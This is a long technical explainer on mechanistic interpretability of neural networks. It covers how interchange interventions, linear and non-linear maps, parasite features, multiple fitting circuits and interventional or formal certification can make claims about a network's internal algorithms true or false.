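The earlier three-neuron network, whose output copies its second neuron, shows what extra freedom in the mapping can do. Swapping the first neuron's value showed that Program A, which adds x and y first, was wrong. On [1, 3, 5], the neurons hold x + y = 4, x + y + z = 9 and z = 5. On [4, 5, 6], the first neuron holds 9.

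A linear map can replace the second neuron's value with its value minus the first neuron's. The run on [1, 3, 5] then becomes 4, 5, 5. Swapping in the first number from the other run gives 9, 5, 5, and converting back gives 9, 14, 5. The network outputs 14, as Program A predicts, but only because the conversion added z to the first neuron's value, which the network itself never does.

### Any network can match any algorithm

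Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if maps can be arbitrary invertible functions, some map perfectly matches any network to any algorithm for its task, so that every interchange intervention has the predicted result. The theorem has five conditions:

- One could list all the possible inputs one after another, as one could with texts or digital images.
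- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

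These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the condition that no information is lost. The condition about outputs can fail in language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens, but it seems to hold well enough in practice.

The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. For example, the network that adds three digits has 1,000 inputs, which we can number by their digits, so that [1, 3, 5] is input 135. If the site has two neurons, the map converts the activations for input 135 to the pair (135, 135), and does the same for every other input. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole input.

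If a researcher swaps in the first coordinate from [4, 5, 6], the result is (456, 135). No ordinary run produces a pair of different numbers, so whoever builds the map can convert this pair back to any activations not already assigned to another pair. To match the program that adds x and y first, they choose activations that make the network output 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. If they do the same for all 999,000 mixed pairs, that program gets a perfect score. If they instead choose activations that lead to 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, and treat the other pairs the same way, the program that adds x and z first also gets a perfect score.

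Neurons take real-number values, and there are far more real numbers than inputs, so the construction never runs out of unused activations. For programs with several variables, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and the spare neurons carry the information forward.

The map does all of the program's arithmetic here, acting as a lookup table. The network only has to produce different activations for different inputs and have some activations that lead to each output. A rotation can store much less of such a table. Rotating two neurons involves one adjustable number, the angle, and rotating 16 involves 120.

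### Can researchers find such maps in practice?

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. Their non-linear maps were neural networks designed to be invertible.

The first test used the hierarchical equality task, the comparison of two pairs of objects described in the section on causal abstraction. With linear maps, the program that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers of a trained network well but the third layer much worse, which could suggest that the network computes the two comparisons early and then merges them. With non-linear maps, the program fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons were computed. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on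 an untrained network with random weights.

One program's accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This program copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. Further experiments suggested that the network's activations identify the first object, but that the non-linear maps were too small to use that information.

Sutter and colleagues then studied a name-completion task in language models. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right answer is "Juana". The proposed program has one yes-or-no variable for whether the giver is the person named first, and uses it to choose between the names. They tested the program on Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

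The non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it requires the model to answer correctly on ordinary inputs. But that condition matters only when the swap leaves the activations unchanged. A swap between two different sentences normally creates activations that neither sentence produces, and the map can then send them wherever the program requires.

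Simpler maps could fit the program as training went on. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers fitted the program almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

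Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear maps reflected something real, but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

Their best evidence for linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are each true when two objects are equal. A network can compute "P and Q" and "Q and R" first, or it can compute the equivalent "Q and (P or R)". The researchers used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first method. With linear maps, that method scored perfectly at the trained layer and the other scored about 75%. When they trained another network to follow the second method, that method scored higher with linear maps, and the first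 scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, both methods scored almost perfectly in both networks.

So the test could distinguish the true algorithm from a false one only with linear maps. But the test was easy for linear maps because the training had put each variable in its own set of neurons. It might be harder with a network that learned its own way of storing the variables.

### Linear maps can create false matches too

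*Parasite Features*, by a group that includes Sutter and Minder, shows that restricting maps to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem. A parasite feature is a false match that joins two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and shifting the activations along the other changes the output.

The paper's thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". A copy of the model has one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Nothing in the network uses its value, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Could a swap make it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural?

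Suppose the model represents number by a value of −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so their gender and number values are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, one new coordinate lies halfway between gender and number. Swapping this coordinate from the "woman" run into the "man" run adds 1 to both values, and the result is (0, 0.5). The number value is now positive, so the model predicts a plural verb. The swap changed the number value only because the two words differ in gender, although the model never connects gender and number.

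For any linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

new activations = base + (difference along r) × w

Here r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between the source and the base, and w is the direction in which it moves the base. In a rotation, r and w are the same, but a more general linear map can measure along one direction and move the base along another. In the three-neuron example, the map measured the difference in the first neuron and changed the first and second neurons together.

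*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can always create such a false match under three conditions:

- Some direction steers the output. Beyond a threshold on one side the network gives one answer, and beyond the threshold on the other side it gives the other.
- Some direction separates the inputs into two groups, with a gap between them.
- The groups are tight enough, compared with the distances involved, that swaps between groups can cross the steering threshold while swaps within a group don't.

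For example, suppose the two groups lie beyond −1 and +1 on the separating direction, and each is at most 0.4 wide. On the steering direction, which is perpendicular, every input is at −2 or 2, and the answer is fixed below −0.5 and above 0.5. Suppose the map multiplies differences along the separating direction by 2 and adds the result to the steering direction. A swap between groups then moves the activations by more than 4, from −2 to beyond 2, which changes the answer. A swap within a group moves them by at most 0.8, so from −2 they reach at most −1.2 and the answer stays the same. Any multiplier between 1.25 and 3.75 would work.

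The conditions don't require the two directions to be related. But the proof relies on the program already giving the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, so a program that doesn't would still fail.

Rotations are safer because they can't amplify a difference, but the paper proves a similar theorem for them. That theorem has a stricter condition, which requires the two groups to lie far apart compared with the range of values along the steering direction.

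### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

The researchers looked for parasite features in real language models, using maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates.

In the first task, the false program makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. In Pythia-1B, swaps found with the maps strongly affected the verb at many layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap made the false program's verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figure was about 12 times for both kinds of map, so using a rotation did not reduce the effect.

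This program is easy to rule out from the models' ordinary outputs, since they continue "the woman" with "is". The second task is more worrying because its program is plausible and gives the right answers.

When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A published benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models have a variable for this carried digit. If so, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but searches using rotations had failed to find the variable in it. With the slightly more flexible maps, the swaps worked very well.

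Two checks suggest that this was a parasite feature. The researchers first trained maps for absurd programs in which the carried digit changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every one reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Since absurd programs also succeed, the sensible program's success is poor evidence that it has found Llama's real carrying mechanism.

When they then removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. The model therefore hardly needs this subspace to add, even though swaps in it control the answer.

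This check isn't conclusive, because later layers may have compensated for the missing dimensions. The result also doesn't show that Llama has no variable for the carry. The paper notes that the model could store one non-linearly, where these maps wouldn't find it.

The researchers also moved prompts to different points in the two dimensions and plotted how the output changed. In both false matches, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could line up, and singular and plural prompts were already in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

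### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The worry about parasite features extends an older one, the "interpretability illusion" that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In this illusion, a swap works by activating a normally dormant part of the network.

They illustrate it with a network of three hidden neurons. With one set of weights that produces the effect, the first and third neurons copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output, because the first has no influence on the output and the second, which could influence it, never varies.

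On an input of 1 the neurons have values 1, 0 and 1, and on an input of 5 they have values 5, 0 and 5. If, during the run on 1, we replace the value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons with its value from the run on 5, each of those neurons increases by 2. The values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap has the same effect on the output as swapping the third neuron, but leaves that neuron unchanged.

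If we swap the first two neurons completely, they hold 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1. So swapping part of this site changes the output, but swapping all of it doesn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to the same pattern in Makelov and colleagues' results for a language model on the name-completion task. Swapping one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while the same measure was −8% when the layer's whole output was swapped.

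Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output and repeating the swap. If the effect disappears, it was probably an illusion. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) According to *Parasite Features*, they argue that a network may store a variable along a direction that lies partly in the space later layers ignore, so a swap isn't wrong just because it uses that space.

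The rotated network for "p and q" from the section on causal abstraction supports their point. It outputs yes if its two hidden values add up to more than 1.8, so raising one value and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't affect the output. Part of the direction that stores p is a change of this kind. If we swap p from a run with p = 1, q = 0 into a run with p = 0, q = 1, the sum becomes 1.88 and the network correctly outputs yes. If we first remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, the swap copies the sum from the p = 1, q = 0 run, 1.28, and the network outputs no. So the suggested test would reject a direction that stores p.

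Comparing a swap's effect with the effect of replacing the whole site has a similar weakness. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than replacing everything at its site. So an unusually large effect warrants a closer look, but it doesn't prove that a match is false.

*Parasite Features* bases the objection on different grounds. It treats the match as false because the model doesn't connect the separating direction to the steering direction, even if the first carries information that the model uses for other tasks and the second is active in ordinary runs. This criterion seems better, but it is hard to apply. The paper doesn't formally define when two directions are unconnected, and the question is much harder to settle for a carried digit and a tens digit than for gender and verb number.

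### Activations that no input produces

In the illusion example, the swap set the second neuron to 2, although that neuron is zero on every input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Satchel Grant and colleagues, finds that interventions often produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. They tested three popular methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, editing through a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. With each method, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other, even where the interventions had the intended effects on behaviour.

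Some departures are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues call others "pernicious" because they activate hidden pathways and produce behaviour that ordinary inputs wouldn't.

A researcher could reject any swap that produces unnatural activations, but this rule would exclude harmless swaps and could still miss a false match, because the edits that produce one needn't be large. In the illusion example, the edit has a length of about 2.8, while the two natural states are about 5.7 apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes more generally that a swap along one direction never moves the activations further than a complete swap would. With a parasite feature, the edited activations may also resemble natural ones from other inputs. In the gender example, 0.5 is a normal number value for a plural subject.

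### Which maps should researchers accept?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it refutes their theory. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that under a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues grant that a network implements every program for which some invertible map exists, because the map lets someone control the network precisely in the program's terms. But they deny that every such program explains what the network does.

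Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a child succeeds at the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. A lookup table has no entries for arrows, so it predicts nothing about them. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

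Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. Their main name-completion experiment tested the maps on new sentences that reused the same names. When they tested the maps on new names, they could no longer find a match for the random network, even with complex maps. For the trained network, non-linear maps still matched perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. In this experiment, testing whether the maps generalised distinguished the network that had learned the task from the one that hadn't.

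However, testing a map on new examples of the same kind doesn't reveal parasite features. The maps for the carried digit worked on 1,000 sums they hadn't been trained on. Another map was trained to make a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative. On test sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, the swaps made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. Generalisation shows that a map hasn't just memorised a table, but a parasite feature can pass the same test because the directions behind it are general properties of the model.

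Another reply is to restrict the maps in advance. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when a researcher has reason to believe that the relevant variables are linear. That reason has to come from outside the test, since a test that allows only linear maps can't show that the network has no non-linear variables. Researchers who train probes had a similar argument about how complex a probe may be and never settled it.

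*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: mapping each program variable to its own separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The paper concedes that a complicated enough map could still pass. Intervening on several variables at once might expose a map that works only for single swaps, but the lookup-table construction handles combined swaps too.

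The remaining option is to check the particular match. Removing the subspace tests whether the network needs it, and plotting the outputs shows whether the separating and steering directions line up. Both checks can mislead, the first because self-repair can hide the importance of a genuine variable. The evidence for the second comes from only a few tasks.

The absurd programs are probably the most useful check, because testing them requires no theory of how networks store information. If the same kind of map fits "carry 7" about as well as "carry 1", the good fit for "carry 1" is weak evidence for that program. Researchers could routinely report how well their maps fit a few programs that nobody believes the network runs, as drug trials report results for a placebo.

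### Which claims survive a false match?

A swap that works is a real intervention with a real effect, even if the proposed match between the network and the causal model is false. The table applies this to the carried digit.

| Claim | Does it follow from the successful swaps? |
|---|---|
| Swapping this coordinate between sums like those tested will usually change the answer by 10 in the predicted direction | Yes |
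| Removing this subspace will stop the model from carrying | No, and the removal test suggests that it won't |
| When the model adds normally, it stores the carry here and uses it to work out the tens digit | No |
| Changing this coordinate in some other way will have the effect the program predicts | Only if someone tests that change |

An engineer who only wants to control the model can therefore use a false match, as long as conditions stay close to those of the test and the engineer keeps the map, which may be doing part of the computation. But the match is a poor guide to what the model will do without intervention. Someone monitoring this coordinate to catch carrying errors might learn that a sum needs a carry, but not whether the model is about to apply it.

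Researchers might learn which maps to trust from experiments on networks with known algorithms, but they won't learn it by proving more theorems about which maps exist. One team could train many networks to follow particular algorithms, while letting each network store the variables in its own way, linearly or not. A second team, which didn't know the algorithms, would test true and false candidate algorithms using maps of different complexity and the checks described here. If some combination of map complexity and checks reliably accepted the true algorithms and rejected the false ones, researchers would have independent grounds for using it on similar networks. To extend that trust to large language models, they would also need to show that algorithms accepted this way correctly predict behaviour on new kinds of input where the false candidates predict something else.

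## Does it matter if several structures fit the same network?

Even when researchers restrict the maps they use, more than one circuit or program may pass the same tests on the same network. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of an edit has to choose between them or find out whether the choice matters.

### Counting the structures that fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough that the possible explanations can be listed. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

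They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each circuit's neurons with logic gates such as AND and OR, accepting any labels that fitted the neurons' activations. This gave about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

The second search started from two programs for XOR and tried to find groups of neurons that matched the programs' steps under interchange interventions. It found 159 non-redundant mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each program.

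The first number is more worrying than the second for anyone who wants to predict the effects of interventions. Two mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy can't disagree about a swap that both cover, because both predict what the network really does. The labelled circuits only had to fit ordinary runs, so they can disagree about swaps. For example, take two ways of computing XOR:

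```
Program 1: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
Program 2: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
```

Suppose one labelling matches a neuron to the first bracket of Program 1, and another matches the same neuron to the first bracket of Program 2. We run the network on a = 1, b = 1, but replace the neuron's value with its value from a run on a = 1, b = 0. The output should be 0 under Program 1 and 1 under Program 2, so this single swap would show that at least one labelling is wrong.

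The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 labelled circuits and 8 mappings. With five, it had 910,000 circuits and 3,700 mappings. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different account.

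### Many circuits in language models

Researchers can search a language model for several different circuits, though they can't list them all. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that perform the name-completion task when all connections outside the circuit are set to zero. Each new search included a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time but shared only 96 connections. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

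Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence against a single mechanism. However, 20 unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone get more than 90% of the prompts right, so they look like a shared core. Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. When they excluded its three most important edges from the search, they couldn't find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could still find one for each of the two word orders used in the prompts.

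Some of the variety among the circuits also comes from an undemanding test. With another search method, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined edges when the circuits only had to favor the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Different structures can also support claims that are all true. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote them with their values from a question about the first step only. In 28 of 32 cases, across three language models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba in the example). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each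 change the answer.

A model can have two different sets of four neurons where overwriting either set changes the answer. These findings conflict only if someone also claims that one set is where the model computes the answer, or that the answer can't be changed without overwriting that set.

We also have to say which intervention we mean. In another of Yavuz's experiments, on questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those they had on other questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

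### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look different but compute the same thing. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some distracting tokens, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. In each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixture of all four, for a total of 75 circuits.

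The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different edges, but these differences do not show that the models copy rare words in a special way. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other frequency bands, edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also suggested that the models represented rare and common tokens in interchangeable ways. Circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band differed too, so much of the variation came from the search.

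A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. This makes the result for the copying task much more convincing. The tests could still have missed small differences in accuracy, and they didn't examine individual features or token positions.

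Other tasks may really involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of one task sometimes work badly on the other variants. It groups examples that the model seems to process similarly and looks for a separate circuit in each group. A circuit extracted from all the examples together can score well by combining several mechanisms.

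Shared components don't prove that two mechanisms are the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were similar across examples of a task, but also across different tasks, because most contained the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. To find out whether two circuits are the same mechanism, researchers have to test whether each works where the other does and whether their internal values are interchangeable.

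### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

A related question is whether two networks work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so the paper samples some.

For each of the two networks, the method makes variants by changing parts that lie outside its known circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm alone. The method then checks whether the first network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the second network, and scores a point if they are. It does the same for the second network. The final score, called congruity, is

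1 − |points / rounds − 1|

If the networks use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than the other's, so ten rounds give 20 points and a congruity of 0. If they use the same algorithm, each comparison should be close to a coin toss, so ten rounds give about 10 points and a congruity near 1.

The paper tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using 100 networks for each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. Congruity was high between networks that ran the same program, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the name-completion task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different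 circuits.

A researcher might use this method to study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the method needs a circuit for each model before it can make the variants. If that circuit leaves out something important, the variants may not run the same algorithm as the original. Even with a high score, an edit may not have the same effect in both models, so the researcher would still have to test it.

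### Keep every candidate and test where they disagree

For predicting the effects of interventions, we don't need to know which structure is right if all the structures that might be right make the same prediction. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection:

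1. Keep every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Specify the allowed interventions, give each a cost, and set a limit on that cost.
3. Find an allowed intervention on which at least two remaining candidates disagree, normally the cheapest.
4. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat until no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates.

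For example, suppose a network says yes or no to pictures of a single digit. In all the pictures we have, digits from 5 to 9 are red and smaller ones are green, and the network says yes to the red ones. It might be responding to size or to colour:

| Picture | If it reads size | If it reads colour |
|---|---|---|
| Large and red (observed) | Yes | Yes |
| Small and green (observed) | No | No |
| Large and green | Yes | No |
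| Small and red | No | Yes |

We recolour a red 7 green and run the network on it. If the network outputs "no", we discard the first candidate and stop, because only one is left.

A third candidate is that the network outputs yes only if the digit is both large and red. This candidate also predicts no for the green 7, so the test leaves two candidates, which disagree about small red digits. If we only intend to recolour large digits, we can stop testing, because both predict the same output for every such change. If we might also replace a large red digit with a small red one, we have to test that too.

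Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the true model is among the initial candidates, every candidate that survives testing agrees with it on every allowed intervention, including those nobody has run. The true model never makes a wrong prediction, so it is never discarded. Testing ends when the survivors all make the same predictions for every allowed intervention, so they must agree with the true model. Each test removes at least one candidate, so testing must end if the list of candidates is finite. We can check that it has ended without knowing which survivor is true.

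### Why observation can't give this guarantee

If we had only the observed pictures, we could do no better than guess whether the network reads size or colour. If we say size and it reads colour, we are wrong about both kinds of unseen picture. The same is true if we say colour and it reads size. If we toss a coin to choose, we are wrong half the time on average, whichever it reads.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version. They consider the two candidates that fit the data but disagree on the largest share of the allowed interventions. For any method that uses only observations, the expected error is at least half that share if the truth is a particular one of the candidates that fit the data. The method gives the same answer whichever of the two is true, so it can't be close to both. More data of the same kind doesn't help if it never includes the situations that would separate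 the candidates.

Anyone who has the network can overcome this limit by running it on new inputs, as with the functions f and g earlier. The procedure shows which inputs are worth trying.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer. When small (0 to 4), it selects the second digit, and when large, it selects the third. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. Each digit has a hue between green and red, and in the observed images large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green.

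They first trained ordinary image classifiers on up to 60,000 such images. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed the hue of one digit or swapped it for a digit of the other size, the classifiers mislabeled 26% of the edited images, judged by the correct, shape-based labels. Labeling by hue gives about the same error rate, so the classifiers had apparently learned to classify by hue. When one digit in ten had a random hue during training, the error on edited images fell to 3%, because the training data then included some images for which hue and shape give different labels.

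The researchers tested the certificates on a separate set of networks, in which each digit has its own small sub-network that reduces it to a single number, and a router passes the selected digit's number to the output. An auditor doesn't know how each number depends on the digit's size and hue. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the researchers used an exact optimisation method to check whether any two remaining candidates still differed by more than 0.05 in output probability.

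For each image, the researchers allowed any set of hue changes that added up to at most half the range from green to red, which gave about 212 possible interventions. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions to issue a certificate covering all of them. The total hue change was 4.0, compared with 33.9 when the researchers chose interventions at random with the same stopping rule.

They then checked the certificates by running every allowed intervention. In all 1,728 runs, across several versions of the experiment, the certificate was correct whenever the network's true behaviour was among the candidates. This was the case for 96% of the images. For the rest, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

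These results are strong, but each certificate covers limited edits to one image. Certifying a network's behaviour on thousands of images would take many more tests, unless researchers could apply what they learned from one image to others.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

The guarantee fails if the true model isn't among the candidates, and the procedure may not detect that it's missing. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks to show this. Each has a unit that seems to represent the pointer digit, but the router doesn't use that unit and instead gets the pointer from a second sub-network. The unit and the second sub-network agree on the observed images, so the candidates fit the data perfectly.

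Every candidate predicts that overwriting the unit will redirect the router, but overwriting it does nothing. The procedure doesn't detect this error because it only runs interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and a larger total change, 97% of the runs ended with a wrong certificate.

When only edits to the image were allowed, all the certificates for the same networks were correct. The candidates described how the networks responded to changed images, even though they were wrong about the internal route. An engineer could use them to predict the effect of recolouring a digit, but not of overwriting the unit.

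A probe would not have exposed the problem. In a simpler version of the experiment, with pure red and green ink, the unit ignored by the network still gave the correct size of the pointer for 99% of digits whose colour didn't match their size. Anyone who only decoded the unit would probably conclude that the network used it.

As a remedy, the researchers test some interventions at random after issuing a certificate, including ones on which the candidates agree. Twenty random tests refuted 69% of the wrong certificates. Whether 20 tests are enough depends on how many interventions a certificate gets wrong. A certificate that is wrong on 5% of the allowed interventions has a 36% chance of passing 20 random tests (0.95²⁰) and about a 5% chance of passing 60.

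Another safeguard is to add a candidate in which the unit does nothing. Its prediction for overwriting the unit would differ from the others', so the procedure would have to run that test. This only catches mistakes that someone has thought of. Bypasses are a realistic concern in language models, where self-repair and the many circuits Chen and colleagues found suggest that information often has more than one route.

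### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Random tests can miss rare failures, but for small networks, researchers can sometimes prove that there are none. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of a circuit beside the full network and give both the same input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a continuous region around a given image.

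They used this check in a search that removes components one at a time, and compared it with the usual approach of checking only sampled inputs. In both cases, they set the removed components to zero. The table shows how many of the circuits from the usual approach held across the whole region.

| Images | Circuits from sampling that held | Average time with sampling | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
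| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The circuits found with proofs all held, and they were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues also prove that a circuit still works when the removed components take any values they could have on inputs from the region.

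Neither proof makes a circuit unique. In an example from the paper, a network has two binary inputs and six components:

```
v1 = x2          v4 = x1 XOR x2
v2 = x1          v5 = x1 XOR x2
v3 = x1          v6 = 0
output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 XOR v4 XOR v5 XOR v6
```

The output always equals x2, because everything except v1 cancels out. The circuit containing only v1 therefore matches the network on every input. So does the circuit containing v2 and v4, since x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. Neither circuit contains an unnecessary part. Both circuits also pass the second kind of test if the values of all the removed components come from the same input, because those values cancel too.

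But flipping v2 alone in the full network flips the output. Anyone who took the first circuit to mean that v2 doesn't matter would get this wrong, despite having a proof that the circuit matches the network. The proof covers only the specified interventions, which don't include flipping v2 alone.

Other kinds of guarantee have similar limits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a short symbolic explanation exactly describes a small transformer circuit. Within a stated set of inputs, the solver either proves that it does or finds an input where it fails. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovery method would still select the same components after a limited number of changes to its dataset. This removes some of the instability between searches, but the selected circuit could still be one of many that fit the network.

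Network size is the main obstacle to proofs. Hadad and colleagues worked with small image networks and acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models. Their search requires a new proof for each component they try to remove, and a language model has far more components.

### Would this work on a large language model?

Khanzadeh and colleagues' method doesn't need a proof about the whole network, so it may scale better than verification. But their test networks had one unit for each digit, and applying the method to a language model would first require a trustworthy map from the model's activations to the candidates' variables. Finding an intervention that distinguishes two candidates can also be very slow, unless each intervention changes only a few variables.

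The assumption that the truth is among the candidates is harder to satisfy. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what a language model does, so strictly speaking it is false. Researchers would have to accept approximate agreement and use random tests to measure how close it is. If 300 random interventions produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% for interventions drawn the same way.

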